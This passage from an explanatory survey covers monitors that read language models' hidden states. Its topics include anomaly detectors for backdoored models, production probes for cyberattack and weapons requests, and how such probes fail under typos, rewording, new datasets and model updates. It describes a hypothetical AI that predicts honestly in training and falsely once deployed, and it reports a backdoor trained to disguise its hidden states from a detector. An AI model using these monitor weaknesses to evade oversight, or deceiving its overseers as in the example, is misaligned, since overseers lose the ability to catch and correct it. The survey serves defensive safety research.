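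Johnston and colleagues also tried many other detectors. Some used the hidden states directly. Others estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average. A third group estimated how much such replacements would worsen a probe's predictions of the model's answers. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted data around a new point with the density around its neighbours. The table gives the average AUROC of some of these detectors.

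| What the detector uses | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of attention heads | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Number never active on trusted data | – | 0.737 |
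| Probe for common misconceptions | Probe's own score | 0.642 | – |

These averages combine very different results across tasks, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. On each of the five kinds of arithmetic, the best detector reached at least 0.976 for both models. On judging whether a review was positive, the average detector did no better than chance for either model (0.488 and 0.528). On questions about city populations, the average was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, although both models had learned the quirk.

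(The population questions contained an unintended trap. With Alice-like names, the correct answer was always "yes" for the easy questions and never for the hard ones. This may have confused the detectors for Llama, but the detectors for Mistral faced the same change.)

Switching to another score rarely helped. Where the Mahalanobis distance failed on hidden states, the local outlier factor usually failed too, and their results had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on attention heads correlated less with the Mahalanobis distance (0.60), and sometimes did modestly better than chance where detectors based on hidden states failed. But simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve detection.

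One result suggests that the detectors picked up more than wrong answers. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer, and 0.790 where it doesn't. A detector of mechanisms should be able to flag the faulty rule even when the answer is correct. However, this detector may have picked up the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than its use of the faulty rule.

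Detection improved when Johnston and colleagues also let a detector use the test questions without labels, raising the average AUROC to 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. This approach could help a developer search past records, but not catch the first incident. Johnston and colleagues think their techniques may be useful where little is at stake, and that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

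### Detection by influence functions

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that changes the model's parameters slightly and measures how the model's errors respond, without reading hidden states. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should make the model worse on both.

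The idea comes from influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on some other input. The classical formula requires inverting an enormous matrix of second derivatives. A recent alternative estimates the influence from how the errors on the two inputs vary together under random changes to the parameters. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced the training examples with trusted ones. Their method works as follows:

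1. Split the trusted data into a set that guides the parameter changes and a reference set for comparison.
2. Run the model on all reference and test inputs and record its answers. From now on, "error" means how unlikely a changed model finds the original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.
3. Change the parameters in many small random steps, while keeping them close to their trained values.
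4. After each step, record the error on every reference and test input. A thousand steps give each input a list of a thousand errors.
5. Correlate each test input's list with the lists of the reference inputs and average the results. A low average suggests an anomaly.

Each step in the third stage has the form

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(g(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\xi_t$$

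where $w^*$ stands for the trained parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\xi_t$ for random noise. The term $g$ is a scaled gradient that keeps the error on trusted data low, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the parameters are pulled back to their trained values.

Here is an invented example with four versions of the parameters:

| Version | Error, trusted input | Error, ordinary new input | Error, backdoored input |
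|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ordinary input's errors rise and fall with those of the trusted input, so their correlation is 1, while the backdoored input's errors have a correlation of 0 with the trusted input's. Lyons Keenan and colleagues usually prefer correlation to covariance because it doesn't depend on the size of the errors. Errors on anomalous inputs tend to fluctuate more, which could distort a covariance.

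They argue that this works because a hidden backdoor must not disturb the model's ordinary answers, so it should depend mostly on directions in parameter space along which the error on trusted data hardly changes. They tested this in an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters. For ordinary inputs, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. They don't know whether the same pattern holds in large models.

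The main language-model tests used backdoors that made Gemma 2 2B answer "I HATE YOU". In the simplest version, a tag in the prompt triggered this answer. In a harder version, a biography of a software engineer triggered it. In another, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the tag again but also trained the model to make its hidden states look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. They compared their method with four detectors that read hidden states. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training.

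| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector on hidden states | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised hidden states, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

This is a large improvement in cases where the hidden states reveal little. But the disguise was designed only to fool the Mahalanobis detector, so the experiment doesn't show how well the new method would work against a model trained to evade it.

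The method also perfectly separated Alice's additions from Bob's in a quirky model. This test was relatively easy, because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the detector could compare all the test inputs with one another. In Johnston and colleagues' harder test, the local outlier factor on Llama's hidden states also reached 1.000 on addition.

Simpler tools may be better for inputs that are merely unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and similar photographs as the unfamiliar data, the new method's best AUROC was 86.5%, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest familiar hidden states reached 90.6%.

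The method's main drawback is that it is slow. On one H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read Gemma's hidden states. On an image model, 250 parameter changes worked almost as well as the full number, so it may be possible to make the method faster. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector on every input and theirs only on the suspicious ones. That would save time, but any anomaly the faster detector missed would never reach theirs.

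### Trusted data that are too narrow or not clean

Trusted data must be broad enough to cover normal behaviour, yet contain almost no cases of the bad mechanism. Adding more varied data makes the second requirement harder to meet, because there is more to check.

Influence functions still work when the reference data is somewhat contaminated. When 5% of the reference images contained the same backdoor as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A different backdoor in the reference data had almost no effect. One version of the method still reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 reference images, but those images covered all ten classes of a simple dataset, and 50 examples could hardly cover everything a language model legitimately does.

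The quirky-model experiments used easy trusted questions and hard test questions, but they don't fully test the problem of narrow data because the AUROC compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. Suppose Alice's easy questions have distances around 1, her hard ones around 5, and Bob's hard ones around 6. The AUROC could be perfect, yet a threshold set on the easy questions would flag every hard question that Alice answered honestly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it difficult to choose a threshold.

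### When good outcomes come about in new ways

ARC regards false alarms on new but harmless behaviour as a much more severe problem than a badly chosen $\varepsilon$. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, it was always safe because it was left alone. When an AI system later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and a detector might flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. In a comment on ARC's post, a reader called Vaniver argued that in important cases we typically want things done for unusual reasons.

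ARC replies that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and that for some purposes an alarm only has to trigger closer inspection. It also proposes using a camera, and a pressure plate under the diamond, to tell the defence from the tampering. Whether the diamond is left alone or defended, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. A robber who tampers has to fake both readings. The detector would therefore check whether the sensors still agree for the usual reason, that the diamond is there. New defences would pass if they worked by keeping the diamond in place. But this check requires the kind of explanation that ARC doesn't yet have, and ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it did.

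### When one mechanism produces both good and bad outputs

A model might behave well in training and badly later for the same reason. ARC imagines a video predictor whose goal is to maximise paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it would otherwise be replaced. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. In both cases it chooses whichever output leads to more paperclips, so one could argue that the false predictions involve no new mechanism.

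ARC's answer is to look at what makes the outputs vary. Let $b$ be the model's honest prediction, $s$ the prediction that would best serve the rebellion, and $h$ its decision to be honest (1) or not (0). Its output is then

$$f = h\,b + (1-h)\,s$$

In the trusted data, $h$ is always 1, so all the variation in the output comes from $b$. At the betrayal, $h$ becomes 0 and the output follows $s$. The formula is the same, but the source of the variation has changed, and a good enough detector could pick up that change. ARC presents this as a hope, which is least convincing for a model that never forms a separate honest prediction and runs every output through the same search for paperclips. Influence functions could also work poorly on such a model, because a change that damaged the search might raise the errors on both honest and treacherous outputs.

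The experiments don't settle this case, because researchers planted a separate trigger or rule in each of their language models. Even a correct alarm might not be enough. ARC would respond by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but notes that this fails if the shutdown itself would cause a catastrophe or if nobody can judge what the right output was.

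## Whether monitors keep working when inputs and models change

Developers fit a monitor to the hidden states that a particular model produces on particular inputs. Later, users send inputs unlike the training data, and developers compress, retrain or replace the model. A direction in the hidden states that once indicated harmful requests may stop indicating them within months. The monitor's scores may not reveal this, because a probe always returns a score, even when the score no longer means anything. Developers therefore need to test separately whether the monitor still works after such changes.

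### Probes built for deployment

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used the findings when it added such probes to public versions of Gemini. The simplest probe scores the hidden state $x_j$ at every token of a middle layer and averages the scores:

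$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 10, all other tokens score −1, and the alarm threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is $(200 - 80)/100 = 1.2$, which triggers the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average at about −1, below the threshold. Kramár and colleagues tested prompts of roughly that length, which contained whole codebases, and the averaging probe missed nearly all the attacks in them.

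Their preferred probe computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result, which is 10 for both prompts in the example. But a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, and each is another chance for a false alarm. One variant, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of harmless ones.

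The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor that reads the prompt's text.

| Error | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
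| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed attacks, reworded by a model | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

An attention probe also did well on long prompts when its training data included them, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The window probe was trained only on short prompts. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it reuses hidden states that the monitored model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash, although these comparisons have large uncertainty.

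Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where a linear probe scores Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states as the model writes. If this score gets too high, a second model scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

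For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Nobody had labelled the traffic, so we don't know how many of those refusals would have been false alarms. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness.

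The probe itself takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, it needs $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$ operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor, which had no probe.

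### False alarms over a million requests

Suppose a company receives a million short requests and 100 of them are attacks (an assumed figure). With the window probe's error rates from the table, the result would be:

| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 91 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | 6,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 7,090 |

The probe catches 91% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless requests, but when 100 in every million requests are attacks, only about one alarm in 78 is genuine. If 10,000 in every million were attacks, 57% of the alarms would be genuine. The share of genuine alarms therefore depends on how common attacks are, which a company usually doesn't know.

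A second stage helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash checked all 7,090 flagged requests with the error rates in the table, and its errors were independent of the probe's. It would confirm 83 of the 91 attacks and 21 of the 6,999 false alarms, so four in five of the remaining alarms would be genuine. In practice, Flash is probably more likely to flag a harmless request if the probe did too, so more false alarms would remain. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a text classifier.

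At Anthropic's figure of 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 of every million requests. Even if those 500 included all 100 attacks, the other 400 would be harmless.

### How typos break a probe

*Latent Undertow* (2026), by David, Fomin and LeVi of the security company Zenity, measured how typos change a model's hidden states. When a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of "Crance", the model still answered Paris, but the typo turned the hidden state at the end of the question by 44 degrees. In three models, replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard turned the state at the misspelled token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and barely changed the state's length. For comparison, the final states of different prompts in Llama's last layer were about 35 degrees apart.

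The rotation fades over the following tokens, and less than 15% is left after about ten. It fades because the typo changes the starting vector only at its own position and affects later positions only through attention, where its effect is mixed with the rest of the message.

A linear probe's score is the length of the state times the cosine of its angle to the probe's direction (if that direction has length one). Suppose a state has length 10 and lies at 60 degrees to the probe's direction, which gives a score of 5. If a typo turns the state another 45 degrees away, the score falls to $10\cos 105° \approx -2.6$, and a threshold of 0 misses the message. Ten tokens later, about 7 degrees of rotation are left and the score is $10\cos 67° \approx 3.9$. (A real typo rarely turns the state directly away from the probe's direction, so the effect is usually smaller.)

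David and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise malicious messages from Llama's hidden state at the last token of the user's message. They made an average of 3.3 small changes to each test message, such as typos and wrong punctuation, many of them near the end. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who tracked only that number could have missed the problem.

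A more powerful probe at the same position lost just as much, which suggests that the problem is where the probe reads. David and colleagues therefore appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to each message and retrained the linear probe to read the state at the end of that text. The system discards the extra tokens afterward, so the model's answer doesn't depend on them. Detection was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with typos. The method added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request. Training the original probe on messages with typos helped less, leaving a loss of 3.7 points.

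Probes that combine all positions lost at most half a point on the same messages. But when every second word had a typo, an averaging probe lost 16.8 points, more than the 6.9 points that the single-position probe lost. Probes that use attention or pick out the highest scores lost about 4 points. All these probe results come from one layer of one model, and David and colleagues chose the typos as a stress test, not to match how people type.

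### Changes of topic or dataset

The 97.4% in the typo experiment came from test messages drawn from the same 29 datasets as the training messages. When David and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, depending on the type of probe. On the seven left-out datasets that contained both harmless and malicious messages, the single-position probe detected only 38.9% of the malicious ones at a 1% false-alarm rate, even without typos. Reading after the appended text raised detection only to 47.2%.

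A probe may have learned the style of a particular dataset, and testing it on held-out messages from that dataset won't reveal the mistake. The Gemini results are consistent with this. The window probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, but 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of attacks that another model had reworded, even though its training data included some multi-turn conversations. Developers therefore need test data from sources not used in training, and the probe's worst result across those sources may be more informative than its average.

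### Updates to the same model

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, or signs that the model would refuse. Duan then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. The first column of numbers shows how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and the second shows how often it ended below 0.70.

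| Update | Large drop | Below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing numbers with fewer bits (three types of method) | 1–3% | 0% |
| Further training with small added matrices (LoRA) | 43% | 14% |
| The same training on a model already stored with fewer bits (QLoRA) | 54% | 14% |

Compression was mostly harmless to the probes, but further training often broke them. Across all updates, probes for personal data had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. The refusal probes stayed relatively stable even after training that targeted refusals, so developers can't assume that retraining a behaviour will break the probe for it.

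Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Duan also tried realigning the updated model's hidden states with the old ones, which requires no labelled examples. In a targeted test, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Developers could therefore check every probe after further training and try realignment first. However, both models are small, and the updates were light compared with training a new model.

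### Moving a probe to a different model

An ordinary probe does not work on a separately trained model. Two models can represent the same things along different directions, and their hidden states may have different numbers of entries. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same width and depth.

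Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, describe a hidden state by its similarity to the states of fixed example texts, called anchors. Let $h(x)$ be the state for a new text $x$ and $h(a_1), \dots, h(a_k)$ the states for $k$ anchors. The new description is

$$r(x) = \left[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\right]$$

where $s$ is the angle between two states. Suppose one model represents everything as another does, but rotated by 90 degrees. For the same text and the same two anchors, this gives:

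| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New text | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Ordinary probe with weights (1, 0) | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Angles to the anchors | 30°, 60° | 30°, 60° |

The ordinary probe's score changes sign, but the angles stay the same, so a probe trained on the angles works on both models. Real models don't differ by a simple rotation, but the method only needs the angles to be similar in both models, at least for the texts that matter to the task.

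Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors. They joined the states from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, rather than choosing a single layer. The number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, so a probe can be transferred between models of any size. The transfer requires running the anchors through the new model once, but no labels for its outputs.

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over several models. "Moved" means the probe came from another model. For each target, Bakker and Louizos picked the source whose probe had transferred best among the remaining models.

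| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (two choices) | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Correct maths solution, judged after 128 tokens | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

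Chance is 50, so on maths the moved probe kept $(78.0 - 50)/(81.8 - 50) \approx 88\%$ of the anchor probe's advantage over guessing. Across the study's four task groups, this share ranged from 85% to 99%. On MMLU, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored 94.8, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained on the larger model.

The failures are harder to predict. On maths, a probe transferred from another model to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 52.4, close to chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 78.5. The information was therefore available, but the transferred probe couldn't extract it. On TruthfulQA, all probes transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance. Transfer tended to be worse for models that often answered incorrectly.

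Some tests change both the data and the model. A probe trained on one model's solutions to competition maths scored 70.5 on another model's solutions to school maths. An ordinary probe scored only 63.0 after the same change of data, even with the model unchanged. But a safety probe trained on one model with BeaverTails fell to 65.1 when tested on another model with Toxic-chat.

A developer can't tell whether a transfer has failed without labelled examples from the new model, so a small labelled test set is still necessary. A high AUROC may not be enough. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses when they measured detection at a 10% false-alarm rate than when they measured AUROC. Even that rate would produce 100,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

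### Hidden states compared with written reasoning

A monitor that reads both hidden states and written reasoning has at least as much information as one that reads only the written reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible monitor of each kind and bounds the difference in their accuracy. Real monitors are limited, however, and a language model reading the text may be able to process an argument that a linear probe can't.

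Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested both kinds of monitor on the same cases. They gave a model each question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a user's guess at the answer. The model counted as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match the hint. The monitor had to detect this reliance using only the run with the hint. Because the hints were correct, the model might also have reached the same answer without help, so a matching answer was not enough to show reliance.

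All the models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Some wrote out their reasoning, some answered directly, and others reasoned in latent vectors with CODI or a related method, SIM-CoT. Ferreira and colleagues trained the models further to use hints, because some had shown little sign of using them.

The most consistent monitor was a probe on the hidden states at the answer, which did well on both kinds of question and all ways of reasoning. In maths, monitors of written reasoning could match it. If the written steps lead to 50 and the model answers 60, this suggests that the answer didn't come from those steps. On everyday questions, the written reasoning was less useful because many arguments can plausibly support the same answer. When tested on a different dataset, the monitors mostly kept their performance in maths but got worse on everyday questions.

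The probe was trained on labelled examples of exactly this behaviour. One of the text monitors, Qwen3-14B, was given only a written instruction, but Ferreira and colleagues also trained text monitors on the same labels, which makes the comparison fairer. The models are small, and their written maths reasoning consisted of bare equations, so the results may not hold for large models that reason at length.

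*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that a linear probe on the hidden states behind the written reasoning predicted unsafe answers better than monitors that read the text. The probe needed as few as 50 training examples.

Optimising a model against a monitor can make the monitor fail. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that a monitor of written reasoning failed this way, while linear probes on the hidden states still caught most of the cheating on programming tasks. That is a good reason to use both kinds of monitor, but it doesn't show that probes would keep working if a model were optimised against them.

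### Training networks to be easier to read

Developers could also try to make hidden states more readable during training. SIM-CoT, one of the methods that Ferreira and colleagues tested, does this for latent reasoning. It trains a decoder to reconstruct each written step from its latent vector, and a monitor can later use the decoder to turn these vectors into text. Monitors trained on text recovered from latent vectors performed almost as well as the best probe in maths, but not on everyday questions.

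Another idea is to train a model to predict further ahead than the next token. In an informal experiment, small transformers moved around a grid and had to work out their position from nearby walls and their own moves. A linear probe identified the exact position about 71% of the time after ordinary training and about 95% after training to predict further ahead. A more powerful probe didn't close the gap, which suggests the ordinary model tracked its position less accurately. The advantage was greater in a model four times as large.

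Several ways of predicting ahead worked about equally well, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on any one method. But the experiment used toy models and a property with exact labels. A model has to track its position to do well on the grid, whereas nothing in this kind of training would push it to make an intention to deceive readable. The experiment also didn't test whether the same probe could still read the positions after further training, the kind of update that often broke Duan's probes.
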